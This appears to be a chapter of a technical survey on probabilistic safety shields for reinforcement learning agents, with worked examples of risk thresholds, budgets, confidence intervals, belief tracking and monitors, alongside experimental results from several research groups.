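An offline shield computes the risks for all relevant states in advance and stores them in a table. Jansen and colleagues did this for the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They left out the dots, which affect the score but not safety, and this reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They then ran the model checker separately for each decision, considering only the states within ten steps. The largest maze, with four ghosts, needed 269,426 runs and took about five and a half hours on one processor. Because the table stores the risks themselves, a designer can change the threshold later without rerunning the model checker.

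The risk from each ghost was calculated separately to save time, and the results were then combined as if they were independent. This can make an action look safer than it is, because each calculation assumes the agent takes the best escape from one ghost, and that escape may lead towards another.

In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four, the agent never won. According to Jansen and colleagues, ten steps of lookahead were too few to keep the agent from being surrounded, although the shield still improved its scores.

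An online shield calculates risks while the agent operates, and only for situations the agent is about to face. It needs no large table and can account for changes in the model, such as a newly blocked corridor. But the calculation has to finish before the next decision, which limits the lookahead. With the same model, lookahead and threshold, both approaches allow the same actions and so give the same guarantee.

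### From a limit per action to a limit per run

Scarbro and colleagues proved what an absolute threshold guarantees over a run of n′ steps. If the labels and the model are correct, an agent that takes only allowed actions reaches an unsafe state with probability at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

The proof also assumes that the run starts in a safe state where the shield allows at least one action, and that the agent never reaches a stuck state.

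An action's risk includes the chance that the next state is unsafe, so for an allowed action this chance is at most λ. The agent therefore stays safe for one step with probability at least 1 − λ, and for n′ steps with probability at least (1 − λ)^n′. On the ice, with λ = 6%, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within two steps is at most 11.6% by this bound, and 9.75% in the actual worst case.

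The bound grows quickly with the length of the run. For λ = 1%, it is 26% after 30 steps and 63% after 100. To keep it below 1% for 30 steps, the designer would have to set λ to about 0.03%, and many tasks would then have stuck states.

A longer lookahead does not improve the bound, since n does not appear in it. Scarbro and colleagues show with a small example that no better bound holds in general. In one state, the agent can choose between a harmless action and a risky one that causes a violation with probability λ and otherwise changes nothing. The recursion is computed as if the agent will take the harmless action from the next step on, so the risky action scores exactly λ for any lookahead. An agent that chooses the risky action every time reaches the bound. In other models, a longer lookahead can still reveal a danger earlier.

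The assumption about stuck states is harder to satisfy. For example, a robot may be in a corridor with no way back that ends in danger, with a shield that looks ten steps ahead. Eleven steps from the end, moving forward scores zero, so the shield allows it. One step later, the danger is within the lookahead, every action scores 100%, and the robot is stuck. Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of getting stuck has no general upper limit below 1. They suggest measuring before deployment how often stuck states occur, and handing control to a person when the robot reaches one. A longer lookahead or a different λ may remove stuck states in a particular system.

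### Guarantees for whole runs

Designers usually want a limit on the whole run, such as "at most 6% of crossings end in a slip". The simplest way to enforce one is to assume the worst continuation instead of the best. Jansen and colleagues mention this option and warn that it may be too restrictive. On the ice, driving fast in the first cell then has a risk of 9.75% and driving slowly 5.95%, because the calculation assumes the robot will drive fast in the second cell. Under a 6% limit, the robot must drive slowly first and can then choose either speed. A 5% limit blocks both speeds at the start, although driving slowly twice has a risk of only 1.99%.

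A less restrictive shield has to track the agent's past actions. With a 6% limit, the agent may drive fast in one cell but not in two, so the decision in the second cell depends on the speed in the first. The "optimistic" shield of Heck and colleagues keeps a running total. At each step it adds the difference between the risk of the chosen action and the lowest available risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The total may not exceed the limit minus the lowest risk at the start, which is 6 − 1.99 = 4.01 percentage points on the ice. Driving fast in the first cell adds 5.95 − 1.99 = 3.96 points. Driving fast again in the second would add 0.95 × (5 − 1) = 3.8 points and exceed the allowed total, so the shield blocks it.

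This method works on the ice because all surviving robots follow the same path, but it can fail when chance sends robots to different places. Suppose a robot reaches a fork where it goes left or right with equal probability. Each branch offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause a violation, and the designer accepts violations in up to half of all runs. An agent that takes the harmful action on only one side meets this limit, but an agent that takes it on both sides always causes a violation. When the robot chooses the harmful action on the left, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that takes it only on the left and so meets the limit. If the shield allows the action on both sides, an agent that takes it on both sides will exceed the limit. Using this example, Heck and colleagues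 prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable agent alone. The game-based shield can do both only because its limit is zero.

They therefore build shields that enforce the limit while blocking as little as possible. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then adds the choices recorded in a log to the allowed set one at a time, recalculating after each the highest violation probability that any agent could now cause. If this is above the limit, it removes the choice again. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up allowed risk that a useful one needs later. In the fork, whichever harmful action comes first in the log stays, and the other remains blocked.

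In a simulated drone delivery task, an agent without a shield crashed in 24% of runs. With the crash limit set at 20%, the shield built from logs allowed 66% of the agent's choices and kept the crash rate at 20%. The game-based shield allowed 21% of choices. The shield that limits differences in risk allowed every choice and left the crash rate at 24%.

Heck and colleagues also extend their shield while the agent is operating, but only between runs, because extending it during a run would be unsafe. In the fork example, the shield could approve the left action in a run where the robot goes left, and the right action in another run where it goes right. Each approval would look acceptable by itself, but together they would allow a violation in every run.

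A different solution makes the agent plan its risk in advance. In the shield of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each state carries a risk budget y, the probability of a future violation that the agent may still incur. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget y(x′) for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

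Σ_x′ P(x, a, x′) · y(x′) ≤ y and y(x′) ≥ β(x′).

Here β(x′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable violation probability from x′, now with no limit on the number of steps. It equals 1 if x′ is unsafe. The agent may also choose between actions at random, and the first condition then applies to the average.

On the ice, the robot starts with y = 6%. If it drives fast, the 5% chance of slipping uses five percentage points, which leaves a budget of 0.01 / 0.95 = 1.05% for the second cell, enough to drive slowly but not fast. If it drives slowly first, it keeps 0.05 / 0.99 = 5.05% and may drive fast afterwards. At the fork, the agent has to set a budget for each branch before it knows which way it will go. It can give one branch 100% and the other nothing, but it cannot give both 100%. This does not contradict the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues, because the shields in that proof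 have access only to the agent's past and present choices, not its plans for other branches.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any agent that chooses according to its current state and budget stays within the limit for the whole run, both during and after training. To compute their bound β, they use interval iteration, which approaches the true risk from both above and below. The usual way to solve the recursion starts at zero and approaches the risk only from below, so stopping early would underestimate it. In their tests, which included a version of *Pac-Man* with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, the shielded agent always stayed within its limit. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, sometimes much more slowly, partly because it also had to learn how to divide its budget.

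### When the probabilities come from data

All these guarantees assume that the transition probabilities are exact, but designers often have to estimate them from recorded experience. Jansen and colleagues learned how each ghost moves by counting its moves in small mazes, and used the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. With little data, these frequencies can be badly wrong. If a robot has a 1% chance of slipping each time it slowly crosses an icy cell, there is a 37% chance that it never slips in 100 crossings, and the estimated risk of driving slowly would then be zero.

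Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with a set of plausible values. The recursion then takes the worst of them:

V(x) = minₐ max_μ Σ_x′ μ(x′) · V(x′),

where μ ranges over the transition probabilities that the data leave open for action a in state x. The shield applies the same budget rule as before to these worst-case figures. If all the sets contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the limit on the whole run also holds with 95% confidence. The researchers report that shields based on single estimates can break their limits, and that their own shield becomes less restrictive as data accumulate.

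Suppose the robot has crossed icy cells 100 times at each speed and slipped once when driving slowly and five times when driving fast. The Clopper–Pearson intervals, each with 95% confidence, have upper bounds of 5.4% and 11.3%. In the worst case, even driving slowly through both cells carries a risk of 10.6%, so a shield with a 6% limit would not let the robot start. With 10,000 crossings at each speed and the same slip frequencies, the worst-case risk of driving slowly through both cells falls to 2.4%, and the shield allows it. Driving fast through one of the cells has a worst-case risk of 6.6%, so the shield still blocks it, although the true risk is 5.95%.

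Adaptive shields update their model while the agent learns. Heck and colleagues mention versions that refine a coarse model as observations arrive, and others that learn to distinguish safe from unsafe actions directly. (A later section covers shields that sample possible futures from a neural world model.) Early in training, the model rests on little data, so a shield that uses single best estimates gives no guarantee at that stage. Using sets of plausible values instead can help, provided the designer divides the permitted error among all planned updates. Adaptive shields are also biased towards caution. If the shield blocks fast driving because of a few unlucky slips, the robot collects no more data on fast driving and the estimate never improves.

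Some adaptive shields learn an automaton from labelled traces, which are records of the labels and actions in past runs. A common learning method starts with a tree that has one branch for each distinct trace, then merges points in the tree if the records of what followed them don't conflict. For the car in the parking lot, all points with a shut gate might merge into one state and those with an open gate into another. The shield uses this automaton as its model of the environment and blocks actions that lead to a violation. Heck and colleagues describe methods that repeat this process throughout training. If the car never drives at the shut gate in any of the traces, the automaton contains no evidence that doing so is dangerous.

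### Wrong labels in the records

Every method in the previous part learns from records in which a labeller has marked what happened. If the labeller is wrong, the learned model is wrong too, and neither the recursion nor the proofs can reveal the mistake.

Missed hazards make actions look safer. Suppose the sensor that records slips misses 40% of them. The data then show a slip on 3% of fast crossings instead of 5%, and driving fast through both cells appears to carry a risk of

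1 − 0.97² = 5.91%.

A shield with a 6% limit for the whole run allows the robot to drive fast twice, although the true risk is still 9.75%. The robust shield has the same problem, because its intervals account for too few records but not for wrong ones. After 10,000 fast crossings, its interval for the slip probability runs from about 2.7% to 3.4%, which excludes the true value. The upper end still happens to be high enough to rule out driving fast twice. After a million crossings, the interval is so narrow that the shield allows it, so more data with the same error have made the robot less safe.

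False alarms have the opposite effect, and for rare events they soon outweigh missed detections. If a sensor misses 10% of slips and reports a slip on 5% of crossings without one, the recorded slip rates are 9.25% for fast driving and 5.85% for slow driving. Driving slowly twice then appears to carry an 11.4% risk, so the 6% limit keeps the robot from starting at all.

If the sensor's error rates are known, the designer can correct the recorded rate r:

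true rate = (r − f) / (1 − m − f),

where m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. For fast driving this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5%, as it should. But the correction depends heavily on f. If the designer has tested the sensor on only 100 slips and 100 crossings without one, f could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, and the true slip rate anywhere from zero to about 9.5%. A robust shield would have to use the upper end of that range.

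Automata are even more sensitive to errors, because they contain no probabilities to absorb an occasional one. If one record wrongly shows an open gate just before the car hits it, that record conflicts with every record in which driving through an open gate was harmless. The learning method can reconcile them only by adding a state that depends on some irrelevant earlier event, which is impossible if the earlier events are identical. If the record instead omits a collision with a shut gate, driving at a shut gate looks harmless, and the shield may allow it.

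The labels that describe the situation before an action can also be wrong. Suppose half of all cells are icy, fast driving causes a slip on 5% of icy cells and on no dry ones, and the ice sensor is wrong 20% of the time in each direction. The records then show slips on 4% of the cells that the sensor reports as icy and on 1% of those it reports as dry. A shield that uses the same sensor can rely on these figures as long as half the cells are icy. On a floor where 90% of the cells are icy, 69% of the cells reported as dry are icy. Fast driving on cells reported as dry then causes a slip 3.5% of the time, more than three times the 1% in the learned model.

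## Blocking actions when the current state is uncertain

The risk calculations so far give one result per state, but a robot that relies on a camera cannot determine its state with certainty. It may get a "clear" reading at the junction when there is a spill, and a blurred image of a taxiway may fit several positions of the aircraft. The shield then has to decide whether to block actions that are safe in some of the possible states and dangerous in others.

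### A risk threshold at the junction

The junction has only two states, so the shield can compare λ directly with the chance of a spill, which is 66.7% after an alarm and 1.16% after a "clear" reading. Any sensible threshold blocks the short route after an alarm. With λ = 2%, the shield allows the short route after a "clear" reading, so the robot follows the classifier. With λ = 1%, the shield blocks that route regardless of the reading, and the robot always takes the six-step safe route.

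At the upper end of the confidence interval for the miss rate, the risk after "clear" is 2.02%, so a cautious shield blocks the short route at λ = 2% too. If the engineers had measured the same miss rate on 1,000 images of spills instead of 100, the risk at the upper end of the narrower interval would be 1.38%, and the same shield would allow the short route, saving about 3.5 steps per journey.

In larger systems an action can have a different risk in every state. An obvious solution is to average those risks over the belief b:

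risk(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · risk(s, a).

This average can be far too low. Suppose a hall too narrow for the robot to turn around in ends at a fork. A hole is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the robot can't sense which. One turn is safe in either state, so the previous section's recursion gives entering the hall zero risk in both states, and the average is zero. But once the robot enters and reaches the fork, each turn carries a 50% risk. The average is too low because the recursion assumes that the agent will know its state from the next step on.

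### Allowing only what is safe in every plausible state

Scarbro and colleagues do without probabilities for the individual states. Their conformal shield works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, a model checker computes the risk of every action in every state, as if perception were perfect. For each state s this gives a list allowed(s) of the actions with a risk of at most λ.
2. At each step, the classifier turns the camera image into a prediction set C, which should contain the true state with probability 1 − α.
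3. The shield allows the actions that are on the list of every state in the set: allowed(C) = ⋂ allowed(s), for all s in C.

The designer needs to model how actions change the state, but not how a scene becomes an image. A table of allowed actions for every possible set of states would be large, since 15 states can form 32,767 non-empty sets. The shield can instead intersect the allowed actions during operation, only for the sets that occur.

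At the junction, the shield allows the short route only if the prediction set is {clear}. The value of λ makes no difference, because the short route's risk is either 0 or 100% once the state is known. Safety depends on the sets' coverage, and sets that contain the true label 90% of the time may still miss every spill, as an earlier section showed. With a separate cut-off that gives 90% coverage for spills alone, the robot would enter a spill on at most 1% of journeys.

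A prediction set can be empty. If the cut-off admits only labels with a reported probability of at least 70%, an image with 60% for "clear" and 40% for "spill" gets no labels. A shield that allows every action that is safe in all states in the set would then allow any action, even though the classifier is unsure. The implementation should replace an empty set with the set of all states.

Scarbro and colleagues aim for a local guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, an allowed action has a risk of at most λ, provided that perception is perfect from the next step on. Because of that proviso, the guarantee would not protect the robot in the hall. The shield also changes which images the agent encounters. The researchers leave to future work both a proof for such shifted data and any bound on the probability of a violation over a whole run. Their bound 1 − (1 − λ)^n′ from the previous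 section applies only to agents with perfect perception. The conformal shield therefore has no proven safety guarantee for a robot in operation, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### Stuck states

An aircraft near the left edge of a taxiway must steer right, and one near the right edge must steer left. If the prediction set (the positions the aircraft might be in) contains both, there may be no action that is safe in both. The shield then blocks every action, even though each position has a safe one.

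These stuck states differ from the dead-end corridor in the previous section, where the robot knew its position and every action led to danger. Here the robot only lacks information, which another picture may supply. Scarbro and colleagues list several possible responses, including taking another reading, going straight on, halting and alerting an operator. A floor robot can halt and wait, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. The robot at the junction never gets stuck, because the safe route is acceptable whether or not there is a spill. A designer who can provide one such action for every combination of possible states avoids the problem.

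The taxiing study shows how often the problem can arise. Scarbro and colleagues used a simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft, placed it at random positions on a taxiway, and saved 5,500 camera images with the true positions. A neural network estimated the robot's distance from the centreline in five ranges and its heading in three, giving 15 states. The robot could go straight, left or right, but with a small probability it moved differently from the command. A run failed if the robot left the taxiway or turned too far. The shield looked five steps ahead. The researchers set the coverage to 95%, 99% or 99.5% and λ to 30%, 20% or 10%, and computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and succeeding for runs of up to 30 steps.

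Higher coverage led to larger prediction sets, and so to fewer failures and more stuck states. Lowering λ also made the robot get stuck more often, but at 95% coverage the increase was small and failures fell. The researchers also tested a baseline shield that treated the network's best guess as the true state. It never got stuck, because each individual state allowed at least one action. The conformal shield completed more runs than this baseline at 95% coverage, but fewer at higher coverage levels, where the robot was very likely to get stuck.

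The highest coverage setting, 99.5%, also relies on very little data. The calibration set contained 825 images, so the cut-off is the fourth-highest score, and a few unusual images can determine how large all the sets become.

Failures fall partly because a run that gets stuck at step 5 ends there and cannot fail later. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rates of stuck and successful runs. Scarbro and Mangal later published all three rates for 20-step runs with the same simulated camera data and a trained controller. At 99.5% coverage, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% succeeded. At 95% coverage, 75% failed, none got stuck and 25% succeeded.

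### Tracking which states are possible

The conformal shield uses only the latest image, but earlier readings and actions often rule out states that are consistent with that image. The standard model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. It extends an MDP with a set of observations and the probability O(z | s) of each observation z in each state s.

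Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use a shield that keeps a list of the states the system could be in. This list is called the belief support, because it contains the states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. After action a and observation z, the shield replaces the old support B with

B′ = {s′ : O(z | s′) > 0 and P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B}.

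Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor, next to a wall, and there is a drop beyond cell 4. Each forward command moves it one cell, unless the wheels slip and it stays where it is. Its only sensor detects the wall only from cell 1. After one command the sensor no longer detects the wall, so the robot must be in cell 2. After a second command the support, the set of cells the robot could be in, is {2, 3}, and after a third it is {2, 3, 4}. The shield blocks a fourth command because the robot may already be at the edge. If the robot backs up until the sensor detects the wall again, the support shrinks to {1}.

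A solver works out in advance which supports are winning, meaning that from them the agent can avoid all bad states with certainty and reach the goal with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to another winning support. This is essentially the game of Alshiekh and colleagues with sets of states in place of single states. The shield also correctly stops the robot from entering the hall. At the fork, the support contains both possible positions of the hole, and neither turn is safe in both, so that support is not winning.

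The designer has to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are. If the rule only forbids bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen in reality, since they can only make the shield stricter. Guaranteeing that the goal stays reachable requires the exact set of transitions, because the model's only route to the goal might use a transition that doesn't exist. If the model meets these conditions, the shielded agent never enters a bad state, during or after training. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action also reaches the goal eventually, though the theorem sets no limit on how long it takes. Carr and colleagues include the goal in the rule because a shield that only forbids bad states may eventually block every action.

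At the junction, requiring certainty makes the shield block the short route on every journey, because the classifier can miss a spill and a "clear" reading therefore never rules one out. The shield would do the same if the classifier missed only one spill in a million. If the engineers found no misses in 100 images and declared misses impossible, the shield would allow the short route after every "clear" reading. The absolute guarantee would then depend on a test that is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.6%, which would mean up to a 0.42% chance of a spill after "clear".

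### Effects on learning

Carr and colleagues trained agents in six grid worlds where the agents observed only part of their surroundings and rarely received a reward. The tasks included reaching a goal on limited fuel and avoiding moving robots. Each figure in the table is an average over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation, and the training figures cover 5,000 episodes.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
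|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

In the last setting, the probability that the shield intervened fell gradually from 1 to 0. There were few violations during training partly because the shield was still active some of the time. But the agent could also learn from its mistakes while the shield still caught most of them, whereas an agent that lost its shield suddenly had come to depend on it. Some violations still occur when the shield is phased out, so Carr and colleagues suggest this approach for cases where a shield is stricter than necessary and a violation is unfortunate rather than dangerous.

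The shield also sped up learning, because the agent spent less time on episodes that ended in an accident. In the task *Obstacle*, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so even an untrained agent regularly earned the reward it had to learn from.

Carr and colleagues also gave some unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input. This helped less than the shield and did not prevent violations, since the agents still had to learn which actions were dangerous by trying them. Combining the shield with the extra input worked well. In *Obstacle*, a shielded agent without the input needed about 2,000 episodes to learn what its observations implied, while one with the input learned quickly.

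In *Evade*, where the agent has to reach a goal without colliding with a moving robot, the shield made little difference to learning. It blocked few actions, and most of those had only a tiny chance of causing a collision, so an unshielded agent that took them rarely hit the robot. The shield also did not direct the agent towards the goal, which random actions reached in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it.

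The main limit is computing time, because the number of possible supports grows exponentially with the number of states that produce the same observation. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses this by dividing the task among several smaller shields and capping the size of the supports each one handles.

### Keeping a range of beliefs

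A belief support treats a state with 49% probability the same as one with 0.01% probability. An ordinary belief distinguishes them, but it is only as reliable as the measurements of the classifier's error rates. Scarbro and Mangal's shield therefore keeps a range of beliefs that includes every belief compatible with the confidence intervals for those rates. They call the model an interval POMDP because it uses intervals in place of an ordinary POMDP's observation probabilities.

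The shield needs exact transition probabilities, an interval for the probability of each reading in each state, and an existing shield for perfect perception that lists the acceptable actions in every state. It stores the lowest and highest possible probability of each state. After action a and reading o, it updates these limits in four steps:

1. Predict the next state. For a belief b, the probability of being in s′ before the reading arrives is y(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s, a, s′).
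2. Weight each state by the probability w(s′) that it produces reading o, which gives u(s′) = w(s′) · y(s′). Here w(s′) can be any value in its interval.
3. Divide by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1: b′(s′) = u(s′) / Σ u.
4. For each state, find the smallest and largest b′(s′) that any stored belief and any permitted w can produce. These become the new limits.

The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, because each reading multiplies the number of extreme cases. The shield computes wider limits with linear programming, a fast method for problems that contain only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. The product w · y in the second step does not fit this form. If y lies between L and U and w between w⁻ and w⁺, the product must satisfy

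u ≥ w⁻ · y + L · w − L · w⁻ and u ≤ w⁺ · y + L · w − L · w⁺,

and two similar inequalities with U. The program uses these four inequalities in place of the product. They admit every correct value and some incorrect ones, so the limits can only become too wide, never too narrow. The division in the third step needs no such approximation, because a change of variables removes it without altering the result.

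To test an action, the shield adds up the probabilities of the states in which the action is acceptable. It does this for the least favourable belief within the limits and allows the action if the sum is at least θ. (Scarbro and Mangal write β for this threshold.)

At the junction, the initial belief is a 10% chance of a spill. The interval for the probability of a "clear" reading is 4.9% to 17.6% if there is a spill and 88.7% to 98.4% if there is none. After one "clear" reading, the chance of a spill is therefore between 0.55% and 2.16%. The upper limit exceeds the 2.02% calculated earlier because it also assumes the least favourable false-alarm rate. The short route is acceptable with probability at least 97.84%, so a shield with θ = 98% (λ = 2%) blocks it and one with θ = 97% allows it.

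Suppose the robot takes a second picture and the classifier again reports "clear". The upper limit falls to 0.44%, so even a shield with λ = 1% now allows the short route. But in a POMDP, errors in successive readings are independent given the state. The intervals do not account for a classifier that repeats its mistakes, because they limit only its overall miss rate.

### The exact guarantee

Scarbro and Mangal prove two results about the interval shield. The first is that if the true error rates lie inside the intervals, every action the shield allows is acceptable in the true state with probability at least θ, given everything observed so far. This holds for any underlying shield.

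Their result for whole runs needs more assumptions. The run must start in a set of safe states, and every acceptable action must keep the system in that set for one more step with probability at least γ. The agent must also take only allowed actions, which rules out stuck states. Then, with the confidence level of the intervals taken together, the test data produce a shield under which the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

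(θ · γ)^H.

With γ = 1, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure over 20 steps is 36% when θ = 95% and 4% when θ = 85%. Raising the guarantee to 99% would need θ = 99.95%, which few camera-based systems could meet without stopping constantly. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable belief is correct at every step. In one aircraft-taxiing test with θ = 95%, 66% of runs avoided failure, compared with the guaranteed 36%.

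### Results in four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields in simulation. Two were the interval shield and Carr and colleagues' support-based shield. A third updates a single belief using the measured error rates, and a fourth applies the same threshold to the latest reading alone. The fifth keeps up to 500 sampled beliefs instead of guaranteed limits. It runs faster than the interval shield but has no guarantee, because its samples can miss the least favourable belief.

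The four tasks differ in how much a reading reveals about the state. *TaxiNet*, the aircraft-taxiing task, has 16 states and 16 readings, with error rates from a real vision system. *Obstacle* has 50 states but only three readings. *CartPole*, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, has 82 of each. *Refuel* has 344 states and 29 readings, and the researchers hid from the agent whether the tank was empty. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck. For each shield that uses θ, the researchers tried several values and chose the one with the fewest failures.

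| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval limits | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Latest reading only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Possible states only | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many supports |

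In *CartPole*, a reading almost identifies the state, and the choice of shield hardly matters. In *TaxiNet*, the support-based shield found no winning support, because every set of possible states contained states that needed opposite corrections. The two shields that ignore either history or probabilities had few failures in *TaxiNet* and *Obstacle*, but only because nearly every run got stuck. The interval shield completed 53% of the *TaxiNet* runs, and the single-belief shield completed 49%.

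The interval shield's advantage over the single-belief shield is less certain than it appears in the table. Each figure comes from 200 runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two failure rates in *TaxiNet* overlap (20% to 32% and 29% to 43%). Raising θ from 90% to 95% increased the interval shield's failures there from 25.5% to 34%, although a stricter threshold should reduce them. In another *TaxiNet* test, the researchers varied the confidence level and chose error rates within the intervals to cause as many failures as possible. With θ = 90%, the interval shield at its best setting failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 29.5% and got stuck in 0.5%.

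The ranking changes if the designer chooses θ to complete as many runs as possible. The single-belief shield completed 63% of *TaxiNet* runs and 42% of *Obstacle* runs, compared with 53% and 31% for the interval shield, but it failed more often in both. In *Refuel*, the shield that uses only the latest reading completed 97% of runs with θ = 50%, failed in 3% and never got stuck. No other shield did nearly as well, so using history does not always help a shield that blocks actions by threshold.

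The simpler methods are also faster. One decision in *TaxiNet* took 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with interval limits. A single belief is a reasonable starting point if engineers have measured the error rates well. The interval shield is worth the extra computing time in small systems where test data are scarce and the designer needs the formal guarantee.

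### Making risky actions less likely

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, do not use a threshold. Their shield changes the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. If the agent's own policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the shielded policy chooses it with probability

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

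where P_π(safe | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) is the probability that the agent's own choice would be safe. Actions that are safer than this average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

The designer writes rules that connect symbols and actions to safety in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. Neural networks supply the probabilities of the symbols. In an example by Yang and colleagues, a car's sensors report an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. The probability that accelerating is safe is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, or 28%. The shield doesn't need a full model of the environment, but its calculation treats the basic facts as independent. It also assumes the reported probabilities are correct, so a badly calibrated classifier directly distorts the result.

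Suppose the robot at the junction has learned to take the short route 90% of the time. After an alarm, the short route is safe with probability 33.3% and the safe route with probability 100%. The robot's own choice would be safe with probability 0.9 × 0.333 + 0.1 = 40%, and the shielded robot takes the short route with probability

0.9 × 0.333 / 0.4 = 75%.

With the shield, the agent still drives into a spill in half of all cases with an alarm, compared with 60% without it. After a "clear" reading, the probability that the agent takes the short route barely changes, from 90% to 89.9%. A shield with λ = 1% or 2% would never allow the short route after an alarm.

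This is a softer form of enforcement because an action keeps some probability unless it is certain to be unsafe or the original policy never chose it. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state, according to the safety model. If X is the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy, the shielded policy is safe with probability E[X²] / E[X], which cannot be less than E[X]. But this guarantee is only relative to the original policy and sets no upper limit on risk. If the robot always takes the short route, reweighting changes nothing because every other action starts with zero probability.

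Training must therefore also make the original policy safer. Yang and colleagues add a penalty of −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which is zero for a completely safe policy and grows as the policy becomes less safe. Because the ProbLog program computes a safety probability for every available action, the agent can learn to avoid an action without trying it. If the safety information is perfect, the method converges to an optimal policy.

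### Tests with noisy sensors

Yang and colleagues tested their method in a star-collecting game with stationary fires, a version of *Pac-Man* and a car-racing game. The safety sensors were neural networks that were more than 99% accurate. The researchers compared their method with an agent that had no shield and an agent with an earlier shield, which rounds each sensor probability to yes or no and rejects actions it classifies as unsafe. With noisy sensors, the new method led to 51.3% fewer violations during training than having no shield and 24.5% fewer than the rounding shield. Its rewards were 4.5% and 6.5% higher, respectively.

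The researchers conclude that rounding harms safety even when sensors are this accurate. But with perfect sensors, for which rounding makes no difference, the new method still had 25.7% fewer violations than the rounding shield, about the same advantage as with noisy sensors. Most of the advantage probably comes from how the agent learns, since the penalty and the shielded policy are both used in training. A test with much less accurate sensors would show more clearly whether keeping the probabilities helps.

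The racing game showed a different weakness, that a strict shield can do worse than no shield when its safety model is incomplete. The sensors detected grass near the car but did not account for the car's speed, so an action could look safe when the car was already going too fast to stay on the track. Even with perfect sensors, the agent with the rounding shield left the track 18% more often than the agent with no shield. The new method reduced these violations by 50.2%, partly because its agent could learn from the violations it did commit.

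Yang and colleagues also extended the rules to look several steps ahead. In *Pac-Man*, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced the normalised number of violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and slightly increased the reward. Each further step needs sensors for more distant cells, and the compiled program grows exponentially. Evaluating it took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four, which is too slow for training. The method also requires a fixed list of actions, so a car with continuous steering would need an extended logic language, which the researchers leave to future work.

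## Keeping track of past events when some labels were wrong

The methods in the previous section estimate the system's current state. Enforcing a rule that depends on past events also requires knowing the monitor's state, and one wrong label can make that state wrong for the rest of the run.

### One false reading at the gate

Consider the rule "do not drive until the gate is open", ¬drive W open, and a gate that stays shut. Suppose the switch misreads the shut gate as open in 2% of readings, independently each time. A single false "open" moves the monitor to *released*, which it never leaves. A monitor that takes every reading as true therefore wrongly permits driving within ten readings with probability

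1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

The figure rises to 64% within 50 readings and 87% within 100. The rule G(drive → open) has no memory, so with the same switch the chance of wrongly allowing the car to drive is 2% at each step, however long the car has waited, and the next correct reading blocks driving again.

An error lasts as long as the monitor cannot return to its earlier state. If the rule required a new opening for each car, the monitor would return to *waiting* after every departure, and a false reading would affect only one car.

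A simple defence is to require two "open" readings in a row. If errors are independent, this reduces the chance of a wrong permission within ten readings to about 0.35%. The designer has to choose the number of readings by hand, whereas with a belief it follows from the measured error rates.

### A belief over monitor states

A shield can assign a probability to each monitor state instead of choosing one. The exact calculation has to include the environment, because the monitor's state depends on what happened in the environment. Li and colleagues prove that a task with an automaton and uncertain labels is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and an automaton state.

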